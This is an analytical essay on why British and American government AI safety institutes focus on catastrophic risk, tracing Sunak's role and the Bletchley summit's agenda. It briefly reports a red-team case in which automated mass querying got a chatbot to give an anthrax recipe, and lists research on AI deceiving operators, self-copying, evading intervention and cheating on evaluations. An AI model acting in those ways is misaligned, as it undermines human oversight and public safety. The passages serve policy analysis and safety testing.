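# Political leaders, recruits and the priorities of government AI safety institutes

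## The two institutes and the three explanations of their priorities

Britain and the United States each have a government institute that tests advanced AI for danger. Both governments announced their institutes in November 2023, and both institutes made catastrophic risk one of their top priorities, meaning the danger that AI causes mass harm through weapons, cyberattacks or a loss of human control over AI systems. Political leaders may have ordered this focus. The institutes may instead have hired researchers who already feared such outcomes and chose the work themselves. Or people with those fears may have persuaded the leaders first and then supplied the staff. Which explanation is right matters most when the government changes, because a new leader can withdraw an order in a day, while the researchers may stay for years.

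### The institutes today

The British institute, now the AI Security Institute, is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It reports a budget of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public computing programmes worth over £1.5 billion. Its director, Henry de Zoete, used to advise the prime minister on AI. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, came from technology investing, and its vice-chair, Jade Leung, once led the governance team at OpenAI. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announces a further £120 million for testing, research and technical standards.

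The American institute is far smaller. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI). *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) puts its staff at around a dozen. Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal 2026 (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). In June 2026 a House committee voted unanimously for a bill that would write the institute into law at $20 million a year, which the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called insufficient. In November the institute still had $10 million, about one-eighth of the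 British budget, and it had no permanent director and no recent public reports on how particular AI systems had performed (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, 2026).

Much of the testing consists of trying to make a model do something harmful. In The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reporter watched four of the British institute's experts ask a chatbot how to make anthrax. It refused, but after they used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions, it produced a list of materials and a recipe. The institute passes such findings to the model's developer, which tries to fix the weakness. The American institute does similar work. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* commits it to evaluations focused on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons,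 and to assessments of foreign systems. One of these assessments covered GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026.

Neither institute can stop a company from releasing a model. The British one has no regulatory power, and its researchers do not learn how the leading companies train their systems. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, noted that the government elected in 2024 had promised to regulate the development of the most advanced AI but had not yet done so. The British institute has only the access that companies choose to give it. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because it feared the model's hacking ability, and the British institute was the only government body outside the United States that got to test it.

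In the United States, a presidential order of June 2026 set up voluntary early government access to new models. Its text, quoted in both the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* and Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, rules out reading it as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance. Practice may be stricter, since Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) wrote in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a Senate bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration already does. Outsiders have trouble checking this because the White House finalised its testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). If Hashim and colleagues are right, the White House still holds the leverage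 and the testers can only advise.

### What counts as a catastrophic-risk priority

Even an institute with a hundred researchers cannot study everything that might go wrong with AI. It has a catastrophic-risk priority if it puts the danger of mass harm first when it allocates its people, money and time with the models. The British institute's hardest cybersecurity test simulates the IT network of a company that produces sensitive commercial research. AFP's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models completed it in December 2026. The test is a clear example of catastrophic-risk work, because a system that can break into that network unaided could plausibly break into a hospital's or a power company's.

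Bias testing, such as checking whether a model that sorts job applications marks women down, does not fall under catastrophic risk. The harm is real and may affect millions of people, but it is spread over many separate decisions, and no single failure amounts to a disaster. Some work is harder to classify. The British institute has published a study showing that chatbots can shift people's political opinions, and whether that falls under catastrophic risk depends on how large a shift one imagines and who directs it.

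It was not obvious in advance that a government would choose the first kind of work. Ritchie and colleagues describe how British policy before 2023 concentrated on bias, transparency and data protection. A House of Lords committee reported in 2018 that it had considered superintelligent machines and thought the real risks "far more mundane". Some analysts have since criticised the institutes for over-specialising and neglecting fairness and bias. Araujo and colleagues note this criticism but also give the case for specialising, which is that existing agencies can handle AI's effects in their own sectors, whereas the most capable models change so fast that governments need a dedicated body to keep up. This is a reasonable case for the priority, and it does not depend on the fears of the prime minister or the staff, so those fears may not be the whole explanation.

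### Mandate and agenda

An institute's mandate is what ministers or a president told it to do, in speeches, orders and founding papers. Its agenda is what it chose to work on within those instructions, and the evidence for it is the institute's teams, tests and publications. The dispute over causes depends on the difference between the two. If a president orders tests for biological weapons and the staff run them, the staff's private fears aren't needed to explain the work. Those fears explain a good deal if the president asks for "safe AI" and the staff decide that this means biological weapons.

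The American institute's present instructions leave it considerable room to choose its priorities. NIST tells it to evaluate capabilities that may endanger national security and to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", with cyber, biology and chemistry as examples. The instructions don't specify how many people should work on each field, or whether anyone should study a model's own conduct. The institute's research blog has carried a piece on AI agents that cheat on evaluations, a subject not on the list of tasks. This is weak evidence of discretion, because anyone who tests models needs to know whether they are cheating. Other work follows the instructions closely. The list calls for guidelines, and in November NIST opened a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) to public comment, "uplift" being the extra ability that AI gives a person at some task.

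The British institute's choices are easier to see. It lists research on whether AI systems can copy themselves, and on how people could keep control of "somewhat misaligned" systems, whose goals differ slightly from what their makers intended. A general instruction to understand the risks of advanced AI would permit both kinds of research, but it would equally permit a large team working on discrimination.

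Documents can mislead about whether political leaders or recruits made a decision. Ministers seldom draft founding papers themselves, and an adviser who drafts one may later join the institute or bring in friends, so even an early and very specific mandate could be the recruits' own work. An institute's description of itself can also mislead. NIST (2026) gave its advisory committee a list of the American institute's focus areas that March: the adoption of AI across the economy, the international environment for American AI, competition with China, secure deployment, and protection from adversaries. The list doesn't mention weapons. Read alone, it suggests that catastrophic risk had dropped off the agenda, while the official task list suggests the opposite. The tests the institute actually ran are better evidence than either list.

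An institute's freedom to set its own agenda can also shrink. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (October 2026) relayed a report that three senior officials of the American institute would answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. A few weeks later, two former officials described a looser arrangement to the Associated Press, in which staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. If White House officials come to choose the tests week by week, the institute will have almost no agenda of its own to explain, and its staff will have almost no influence, whatever they believe.

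### Three causal chains

According to the *leadership explanation*, an institute's priorities come from a politician who worries about catastrophe, or who has decided for other reasons that the state should deal with it, and who writes that concern into the mandate. Few civil servants know how to test whether a model could help someone make bioweapons, so officials hire from the places where people do. The recruits may be worried too, but their worry is a by-product of their expertise, and equally skilled people with no strong views would run much the same tests.

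According to the *recruitment explanation*, the politician wants something done about AI but has only a loose idea of what, and the institute has to hire quickly. The people most eager to join, and best informed about the newest models, come from the safety community, meaning the researchers, organisations and funders who already believed before 2023 that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Because the mandate is vague, these recruits use it to pursue the problems they were already working on. If the first dozen hires had been specialists in discrimination law and statistics, the same politician would have ended up with an institute with different priorities.

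According to the *persuasion explanation*, members of the safety community convince the leader, directly or through advisers, that catastrophe is possible, and the leader writes a mandate accordingly. The same community then supplies the recruits. The leader's and the recruits' concerns therefore have a common cause, and they would match even if neither affected the other. On this account, without the advocates the leader would probably have asked for something else.

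These explanations predict different evidence, and the order of events is the easiest part to check. If leadership is the cause, a written instruction about catastrophic risk should exist before the first technical staff arrive, and the job advertisements should follow from it. If recruitment is the cause, the early papers should be vague, and discussion of weapons and loss of control should increase after the hires. If persuasion is the cause, events from the mandate onward should follow the same order as under leadership. The only difference is that meetings, briefings or advisers should have linked the safety community to the leader before the leader took up the subject.

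Under the leadership explanation, the choices that the mandate left open should follow the leader's other known wishes, or else vary with what is convenient to test. Under recruitment, they should lean towards the recruits' earlier research. They should lean the same way under persuasion, because the recruits come from the same community as the people who would have persuaded the leader. These choices can therefore distinguish leadership from the other two explanations, but they are of little use for telling recruitment from persuasion.

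A change of leader is the closest thing to an experiment for testing the three explanations. If leaders set the priorities, the agenda should change when a successor with different concerns takes over, with some delay while existing projects finish. If recruits set them, the agenda should stay the same under the successor and change when the staff leave. The persuasion explanation makes a less definite prediction. The mandate should last if the advocates also persuade the successor, and otherwise the new mandate should conflict with the priorities of the old staff.

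Continuity is hard to interpret, though, because anyone in office in 2026 has seen evidence that nobody had in 2023. The New York Times reported in May that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which takes a skilled person about 20 hours. A successor might keep the priority because of such evidence alone, without any influence from staff or advocates. A sharp change of agenda soon after a change of leader is therefore stronger evidence for the leadership explanation than continuity is against it.

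### An example with invented numbers

Probabilities can show how much a piece of evidence should change our view of the three explanations. The numbers here are made up for illustration and are not estimates for either institute. Each explanation starts with a probability of one third. Suppose an archive search finds a written mandate on catastrophic risk that predates the first technical hire. Say the chance that such a document would exist is 0.9 if leadership was the cause, 0.3 if recruitment was, and 0.9 if persuasion was. The 0.3 is well above zero because a recruit-driven institute might still have begun with a paragraph about catastrophe that someone included as a formality or that a future recruit drafted.

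By Bayes' rule, the updated probability of each explanation is its starting probability times the chance of the evidence under that explanation, divided by the sum of these products so that the results add up to one.

| Explanation | Start | Chance of the early mandate | Product | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership | 1/3 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 43% |
| Recruitment | 1/3 | 0.3 | 0.10 | 14% |
| Persuasion | 1/3 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 43% |
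| Total | 1 | | 0.70 | 100% |

The probability of the recruitment explanation falls from 33% to 14%. The size of the fall depends on the 0.3, which is the most debatable of the numbers. Somebody who thinks officials put a line about catastrophe into every AI document of the period might raise it to 0.6, which would leave recruitment at 25% and the other two explanations at 37.5% each. The calculation also treats the explanations as mutually exclusive, but an institute could run cyber tests because a minister wanted them and work on self-copying models because its staff wanted to, and the explanation need not be the same for the British and American institutes.

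Changing the 0.3 does not affect the tie between leadership and persuasion. The two explanations started out equally probable and the evidence was equally likely under both, so they remain equally probable. More early documents would not separate them either, as long as each was equally likely under both. Timing alone counts against recruitment, but it cannot show whether the leader came to the worry unaided. That depends on whom the leader met in the months before the mandate and what the leader had said about AI before those meetings.

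## The case for Rishi Sunak's beliefs as the cause

Rishi Sunak, Britain's Conservative prime minister from October 2022 until he lost the July 2024 election, founded the British institute. It grew out of the Foundation Model Taskforce, which his government announced in March 2023 and funded a month later to help Britain build and use AI. The government renamed the Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November. By then its main job was looking for dangers from AI. Those who credit Sunak argue that the Taskforce's job changed because he became worried about AI in the spring of 2023.

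### How the Taskforce's job changed

On 24 April 2023 Sunak promised £100 million for the Taskforce to work on foundation models, which are AI systems trained on huge amounts of data that can do many different tasks. ChatGPT runs on one. The Taskforce was meant to build "sovereign" national capabilities and spread the technology through the economy, according to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*. Officials expected the first pilots in public services within six months.

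The word "safe" appears throughout that announcement, but it mostly means dependable. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, argued that safe and reliable systems would give the public and businesses the confidence to adopt AI. The government also wanted Britain to be a "global standard bearer for AI safety", a vague phrase. The announcement did not mention bioweapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

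Sunak's stated worries about AI were still modest on 18 May, when he promised "guardrails" for it. The threats in LBC's *‘Guardrails’ will be put in place to regulate growth of AI* (2023) are disinformation and harm to jobs. Six days later he met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Their joint statement, the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), lists risks from disinformation to "existential threats". The Taskforce's job had barely changed, though. The companies agreed to work with it on better public services, and only one sentence gave it a part in AI safety.

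Sunak's emphasis moved to safety in June 2023. In his *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023), on 12 June, he said that Britain was "dedicating more funding to AI safety than any other government". He was referring to the £100 million from April, which he had then presented as money for adoption and national capability. On 18 June he appointed Ian Hogarth as chair of the Taskforce, and the UK government announced in *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* that it would lead "vital AI safety research" before a summit that autumn. Economic growth and better public services were still among the aims.

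By 7 September the emphasis had shifted to risk. In the Frontier AI Taskforce's first progress report (2023), Hogarth wrote that the prime minister had given him the mission of building a team to "evaluate risk at the frontier of AI". He wrote, for example, that a model that writes software nearly as well as people do could make cyberattacks worse, and that one that is good at biology could make biological threats worse. The institute now tests models in both fields, among others. The April aims remained, but less prominently. On 19 September a junior minister told the House of Lords that the Taskforce would also "deliver public sector use cases" (UK Parliament, *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update*, 2023).

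The order of these texts is evidence against the view that the recruits set the direction. Sunak had already called the Taskforce's budget safety money when Hogarth arrived in June. At that point the department had one researcher with experience of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. That researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, is a possible exception, since he had paused his doctorate to join in April and Hogarth credits him with having "materially influenced" the government's safety work. Even so, a single newcomer in a department of about 1,500 people would have needed a receptive minister to influence its work.

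The texts are weaker evidence that Sunak chose the specific risks. Those from May and June refer to "existential threats" and "extreme risks" but do not specify which ones the Taskforce should test for. Cyber and biology first appear as part of its work in September, after eleven weeks of fast hiring and after senior national security officials had joined its advisory board. So Sunak could have ordered work on the worst dangers while other people decided which those were.

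### The Downing Street meeting of 24 May

The New York Times traces the institute to the meeting of 24 May, as does Sunak. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) gives the fullest independent account. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic sat across the cabinet table from Sunak and his officials and politely discussed what AI could do for the British economy. Then Sunak surprised his visitors by raising the risks. According to two people with knowledge of the meeting, he asked why the three had signed a declaration he found worrying, which ranked AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He invited them to a safety summit in November and got each of them to promise his government access to new models before release.

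Sunak remembers it differently. In *AI's Mythos Moment*, an episode of Brad Smith of Microsoft's podcast Tools and Weapons recorded around May 2026, he said that the three men had come to warn him. They told him that their technology was improving faster than they had expected and brought new risks that he would have to deal with while in office. He thought it over that night, told his team the next day that they needed to do something, and held the summit in response. He gave The New York Times a similar account that month, saying the executives had described consequences for government, jobs and national security.

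Whether Sunak was already worried before the meeting or took the worry from the executives depends on who raised the dangers. The official statement doesn't settle this, since it records only that the two sides "discussed the risks". Sunak gave his version three years later, as an adviser to both Anthropic and Microsoft, and it makes the companies look responsible. But it is less flattering to him than saying he had asked first, which would have given him credit for foresight. The accounts are partly compatible, since he may have asked about the dangers and then found the answer more alarming than he expected.

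TIME's account and Sunak's also differ on the summit. TIME reports that he invited the executives to it during their meeting, while Sunak says he thought of it afterwards. The government announced the summit on 7 June, so if Sunak is right, officials went from an idea to a public commitment in less than two weeks. A prime minister in a hurry could do that, but the short interval makes some earlier planning likely.

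TIME's account also has a problem with dates. Sunak could not have read in a newspaper about the declaration that puts AI beside pandemics and nuclear war before he met the three men, because it came out on 30 May, six days after the meeting. Hayward (2023), in *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI*, reported it as new on 31 May, with more than 350 signatories. The UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, dated 7 June, also placed the experts' warning in the previous week.

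Sunak might have seen the May statement privately before it was published. The text existed while signatures were being collected, and a signatory or an adviser could have shown it to Downing Street. In that case someone close to the statement's organisers had access to the prime minister before 24 May, which would favour the explanation that safety advocates persuaded him. Alternatively, TIME's sources, recalling the meeting more than a year and a half later, may have wrongly linked it to a document that Sunak took up soon afterwards and quoted in public that October. An open letter about AI's risks had also appeared in March, with Elon Musk among its 1,000 or so signatories, but the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war comes from the May statement. A mistaken memory seems at least as likely as an early copy. Until someone produces the briefing papers, the question about the declaration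 is poor evidence that Sunak was already alarmed before the meeting.

### The reason he gave

For months, Sunak's main public reason for acting was that the people building AI were themselves warning about it. At London Tech Week he said that "the very pioneers of AI" were pointing to dangers that went as far as "the most extreme risks of all". His article for The Irish Times on the eve of the summit was headlined *Starkest warnings about AI have come from those building it*.

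Sunak made the full argument in the *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), at the Royal Society on 26 October. He said that AI might make chemical or biological weapons easier to build and that, in an extreme and unlikely case, people might lose control of it altogether. Some experts thought that people would never lose control of AI, and Sunak said nobody needed to lose sleep over it. But he argued that leaders had a duty to take the risk seriously, because the harm would be very serious and many of the biggest developers were among those giving the warning. Companies could not be left to check the safety of their own models, he said, because they were competing to build the best ones quickly, and only governments could properly assess threats to national security. He thought laws would be premature, since nobody yet understood the technology well enough to write them. He therefore announced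 an institute that would test the models.

This is a better argument than a simple claim that doom is coming, because it works even for someone who thinks catastrophe improbable. It also shows that Sunak relied on the word of people who knew the technology, rather than claiming to have worked out the danger for himself. If they had kept quiet, he would have had little reason to act. His belief could be sincere and still have come almost entirely from other people. The developers were not neutral either. Talk of machines that might escape human control draws attention to future models and away from the harms of products already on sale, as critics complained at the time.

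Sunak also asked for more than catastrophe testing, telling the Royal Society that the institute would explore "all the risks", starting with social harms such as bias and misinformation. An official who wanted half the staff to work on discrimination could have quoted that line in support. But Sunak himself emphasised the extreme risks. *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023), published a week before the speech, reported that he wanted other governments to call AI capable of "catastrophic harm". Taskforce staff who followed the news would have known that he cared most about such risks.

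### How Downing Street could direct the work

Sunak had unusually direct links to the Taskforce, through which his worries could reach it. Hogarth reported jointly to him and to the technology secretary. The director, Ollie Ilott, came straight from Downing Street, where he had run the prime minister's domestic private office, and Hogarth thanked Sunak for releasing Ilott. No 10's data science team helped to supply the researchers with computing power. However, the Taskforce was still formally part of the technology secretary's department, whose top civil servant was accountable for its spending.

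Downing Street also handled the companies' promise of access. Sunak announced on 12 June that they would give "early or priority access" to their models. TIME reports that a small team inside Downing Street then had to work out what the phrase meant. The government asked for the models' weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained system and the companies' most valuable property. The companies refused. Officials found that they could do the tests they had in mind by chatting with the models, so they dropped the request and privately admitted that it had been a mistake. The companies did agree not to keep logs of the government's tests. Sunak won the promise before his staff worked out what it meant, which is roughly what we would expect if the leadership explanation is right.

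In a 2026 interview quoted in *Rishi Sunak On AI* (Elliott, 2026), Sunak said that a prime minister can push only "a handful of personal priorities" through the system, and that everyone has to know what they are. The summit is his best example. He told Smith that people inside the British government were nervous about holding a world meeting on a new subject at six months' notice, but that he went ahead and championed it himself. If he remembers this correctly, the civil service would not have held the summit on its own.

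The Taskforce already reported to the prime minister in April, when its job was to spread AI through public services. The reporting line therefore can't explain why the job changed, only how a change of mind in Downing Street could take effect so quickly. The government had also promised the Taskforce "delegated authority", copied from the body that bought Britain's Covid vaccines, so that the chair could make decisions quickly. A chair can use that authority to carry out a prime minister's wishes, but also to fill in whatever the prime minister left vague.

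### Belief, legacy or investment

Sunak had other reasons to take up AI safety in 2023, and his government was fairly open about some of them. When it announced the summit, it presented Britain's departure from the EU as an advantage because the country could now act faster. It also said that OpenAI and Anthropic had just opened London offices and that the American data company Palantir would run its European AI development from Britain. At London Tech Week, Sunak promised to make Britain both the best country in the world for technology companies and the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation. By the time of the summit, the New Statesman was describing a strategy of light regulation and public investment, meant to attract the European headquarters of large AI companies.

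ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023) cites critical observers, who saw the summit as an attempt to regain influence Britain had lost after Brexit and to improve an unpopular prime minister's image before an election. Joe White, Britain's technology envoy to the United States, said that Sunak had chosen existential risk to avoid duplicating work in other forums, such as the G7 group of rich countries. On that account, Britain focused on extinction partly because other governments were already working on bias and codes of conduct.

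In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble*, Gill (2023) thought that Sunak should be taken at his word, partly because a summit on AI was unlikely to win many votes. The alternative motive Gill took most seriously was legacy. With perhaps a year left in office and plenty of trouble at home, Sunak might have decided that AI was his best chance to be remembered.

Most of these motives didn't change between April and June, which weakens them as explanations for the new wording. When the government wrote the April announcement, which was about adoption and growth, Britain had already left the EU, the economy was struggling and an election was approaching. By mid-June, the people who built the technology had issued a series of new warnings. This is the best evidence that a real change of belief lay behind the new wording. It isn't conclusive, because the warnings also made the subject famous,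 and an ambitious politician with no fear of AI might have seen an opportunity at the same moment.

Sunak's policy required little sacrifice from him, so his sincerity is hard to judge. He had already committed the £100 million, and he passed no law that would have annoyed companies. Dragos Tudorache, who was steering the EU's AI law through the European Parliament, thought it senseless to see a substantial risk and "do nothing about it". That was unfair to the Taskforce, which by then had a research team and a promise of access to unreleased models. Still, a prime minister who expected disaster soon would probably have wanted the power to stop a model's release. Sunak's actions are consistent with his believing what he said at the Royal Society, that the worst was unlikely but worth preparing for.

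### What he has said and done since

Olson (2025), in *ChatGPT Has Been Handed the Right to Self-Rule*, argues that Sunak's view of AI's dangers has "softened considerably" since the summit. Her evidence is a conversation in November 2025 in which he told her that it was right "not to regulate", because companies were volunteering their models for testing in London and the arrangement worked well. The change is smaller than this suggests, because he had already said in October 2023 that Britain would not rush to regulate, and called it a point of principle. His talk in June 2023 of a home for global safety regulation doesn't fit with his other statements. He has since explained his decision not to legislate by saying that the companies handed over their models because the institute was not a regulator and would not use what it found "as a stick to beat them".

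He has also taken advisory jobs in the industry he set out to test, at Microsoft and at Anthropic, whose chief executive was one of the three men at the cabinet table. In March 2026 he told a room of chief executives that this work had left him "even more convinced" of how much AI would change and how fast, according to Fortune. He took the jobs after leaving office, so they can't show what he wanted in 2023, though a sceptic can see them as a reward for a friendly policy. They are a better reason to be careful with his recent memories, including his account of 24 May, than to doubt the speeches he made at the time.

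By the 2026 podcast, Sunak's position had moved again, towards more rules. Elliott describes him as "paid to keep the regulators at bay", yet he told Smith that an ad hoc approach was probably no longer enough. He wanted a capability threshold above which companies would have to submit their models to an independent expert body, preferably one with links to government. He was speaking after Anthropic had held back Mythos, and he joked that as an Anthropic adviser he was bound to defend the company's conduct. Such a rule would bind Anthropic too, although a company that already gives its models to government testers would give up less than one that doesn't.

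## The case for the Bletchley summit agenda as the cause

In May and June 2023 Sunak warned of extreme risks from AI without saying which ones his Taskforce should test for. His government named them that autumn, when it had to tell the countries it had invited to a summit what they would discuss. The AI Safety Summit met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, and the government published the institute's founding paper alongside it. On this version of the leadership explanation, the institute tests for weapons and loss of control because officials carried those subjects over from the summit.

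### How the summit narrowed its subject

The UK government had only roughly defined the summit's subject when it published the objectives on 4 September. The summit would address risks that the most powerful AI systems created or made much worse. The only example was access to information that could undermine biosecurity, and the text did not mention loss of control. On 25 September, the government settled the subject in a longer scope paper, *AI Safety Summit* (2023).

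The summit's organisers first defined AI safety broadly, as preventing and mitigating harms of any type, whether to one person or to the whole world. They then limited the summit to frontier AI and a few specialised systems with dangerous abilities, and chose two categories of risk. One was misuse, such as a "bad actor" using AI for a biological attack or a cyberattack. The other was loss of control, which they described in a single line about advanced systems that people would want to be "aligned with our values and intentions".

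The agenda left out misinformation, bias, discrimination and the mass automation of jobs. Officials wrote that they did not mean to "minimise" these harms, but that other bodies were already working on them, namely the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), the Global Partnership on AI, the Council of Europe and the G7's Hiroshima process on AI. The UK government was also addressing them through its white paper on AI regulation. Frontier AI, by contrast, seemed to need an urgent international conversation, because companies might soon release far more powerful models whose abilities even the builders could not predict. The summit also had only two days and room for about 100 participants, which was a practical reason to keep the agenda narrow.

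The UK government's log of changes to the paper shows no later revision of the scope, but the summit itself became broader. The programme that the government published on 16 October had separate roundtables on misuse, loss of control and unpredictable leaps in capability. A fourth covered bias, election disruption and global inequality, much the same harms that officials had left to other forums three weeks earlier. In PoliticsHome's *Key Players Remain Unconvinced About The Government’s AI Safety Summit*, Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, said the original proposal was "very much about existential risk and biosecurity" and widened as the government received feedback over the summer.

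Misuse and loss of control, the two original categories, stayed at the top. A draft communiqué quoted by Fortune (2023) on 19 October attributed the most significant risks to "intentional misuse or issues of control". The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) reported that participants found misuse, loss of control and leaps in capability "particularly pressing", though they disagreed about which risks should come first.

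### Who chose the two categories

The scope paper has no named author, but Sunak's two representatives for the summit, Jonathan Black and Matt Clifford, are the people most likely to have shaped the paper. Black was a civil servant on leave at Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government. Clifford ran Entrepreneur First, which helps people start technology companies, and chaired ARIA, the government's agency for ambitious research. They began talks with other governments and the AI companies in early September. Clifford later told MPs that he had arrived in the department ten weeks before 8 November, so he had been there less than four weeks when the paper came out.

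Hogarth credited the researcher Nitarshan Rajkumar with influencing the government's early safety work. According to his Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative profile, *Nitarshan Rajkumar*, he also co-created the summit and co-founded the institute while advising the technology secretary. He listed both among his creations in a farewell post quoted in UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024).

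Clifford had been worried about both categories for months. The Irish Times' *Sunak’s AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons* (2023) reports a television interview in which he said that AI could help create cyber and biological weapons that killed many people, and that without global regulation there could be systems that humans struggled to control. The article is dated 5 June, two days before the government announced the summit. He was then advising Sunak on the Taskforce, which he had helped design that spring, according to TIME.

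Clifford, an adviser to the prime minister, was linking the two dangers in public sixteen weeks before the scope paper. This doesn't prove that he wrote the scope, but the summit may therefore have made official a list that people around the Taskforce already had in mind.

### Whether bias counts as safety

On 30 October more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners sent Sunak an open letter that called the summit "a missed opportunity". The Trades Union Congress (TUC), which represents most British unions, organised the letter with two campaign groups, Connected by Data and Open Rights Group. Cantwell-Corn's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* lists Amnesty International, Liberty and the American union federation AFL-CIO among the signatories.

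The signatories objected to the summit's subject and its guest list. They wrote that AI was already harming millions of people, for example when an algorithm fired a worker or a lender profiled someone unfairly because of a postcode. They called the summit a "closed door event" that speculated about remote dangers from frontier systems while the companies building those systems helped shape the rules. They also argued that tackling present harms would lay the foundations for managing future ones. If they were right, the government's division of labour was a mistake even for someone who cared mainly about catastrophe.

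Some academics also objected to the summit's scope. In comments published by the University of Oxford (2023) the day after the summit, Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute said researchers had already developed many solutions to the "real risks" of today's AI. The summit's outcomes felt to him like a step in the wrong direction, and he criticised the decision to define safety narrowly around existential risk, cybersecurity and terrorism.

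Clifford rejected that reading on 8 November, when he gave evidence to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee for *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). Greg Clark, the committee's chair, asked whether unacceptable bias by an AI was a safety risk. Clifford said he thought it was, and that he also saw misinformation and election interference as dimensions of safety. He described a demonstration that the institute's staff had given at Bletchley, in which a model offered less ambitious advice when the wording suggested that the user was working class.

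In the same session, however, Clifford acknowledged that the summit had focused "in particular on catastrophic risk" and that governments still disagreed about whether to treat bias as a safety issue. Emran Mian, the department's director general for digital technologies, who appeared with him, insisted that safety included present problems. But he also said that existing regulators would deal with "non-safety issues" arising from the use of AI, and that the gap had been "on the safety side".

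Clifford's broad definition is weak evidence about the institute's priorities. The scope paper had an equally broad definition but still focused on two categories. Clifford was also answering questions after weeks of public criticism that the summit had ignored bias. The demonstration is better evidence because someone had spent time building it.

### From the scope paper to the founding paper

Donelan presented the UK government's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), to Parliament in November. The paper lists four areas that the institute's early tests would "likely" cover. The table compares them with the summit's scope and programme.

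| Founding paper, November | Scope paper, 25 September | Programme, 16 October |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-use capabilities: cybercrime, biology and chemistry, weapons, persuasion, large-scale disinformation | Misuse: biological attacks and cyberattacks, dangerous technologies, interference with critical systems | Roundtable on misuse |
| Societal impacts: bias, discrimination, privacy, psychological effects, trust in institutions | Left to other forums and to domestic policy | Roundtable on AI's integration into society |
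| System safety and security: ways around a model's safeguards, insecure model weights | No category of its own | No roundtable of its own |
| Loss of control: deceiving human operators, self-copying, adapting to attempts to intervene, building more powerful AI | Loss of control, in one line with no abilities named | Roundtables on loss of control and on leaps in capability |

The founding paper kept both summit categories and some of the wording. Its definition of AI safety is almost identical to the scope paper's, but adds "understanding" to prevention and mitigation, and "social" to the types of harm. When officials wrote that the institute's scope "matches the scope" of the summit, they were referring to the AI systems it would study (general-purpose models and dangerous specialised ones), not the list of risks. The shared wording makes it very likely that the same officials worked on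 both papers, or that one team copied from the other, but it can't show where the ideas came from.

The founding paper is much more specific about loss of control. It replaces a line about alignment with human values with a list of behaviours that a tester could look for, including deceiving operators and self-copying. People who had tried to test models probably supplied that list, which suggests that the Taskforce's researchers, who were to become the institute's "initial core", had a part in it.

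The officials also added societal impacts, and put them second of the four. They gave disinformation more prominence too. The scope paper had left misinformation to others, but the founding paper counts large-scale disinformation campaigns among the dangers of dual-use systems. The Taskforce's original purpose in April had been using AI in public services and building up British capabilities, and the department kept that work instead of passing it to the institute.

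The summit's preparations may have helped add societal harms to the institute's priorities. According to the UK government's summary of 24 events held before the summit, participants broadly agreed with the focus on frontier risks but also raised bias, deepfakes and jobs. In the same summary, the government said the institute would explore the risks raised in those discussions, starting with social harms. Sunak had made a similar promise in his speech on 26 October. If the consultation had any effect, it made the institute's mandate broader than the summit's original scope.

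The delegates seem to have had little influence on the list. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) records the conclusions of the roundtables on 1 November. The group discussing national policy noted that "further consideration is needed" to understand what work the new institutes would take on. By then the British government had promised an institute covering risks from bias to bioweapons, both to critics in Parliament and to the people it had consulted.

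The founding paper doesn't rank the four areas or divide staff and money among them. The summit can therefore help explain why the institute's mandate included weapons and loss of control, but it explains much less about their share of the agenda.

### A diplomatic gap or a belief about risk

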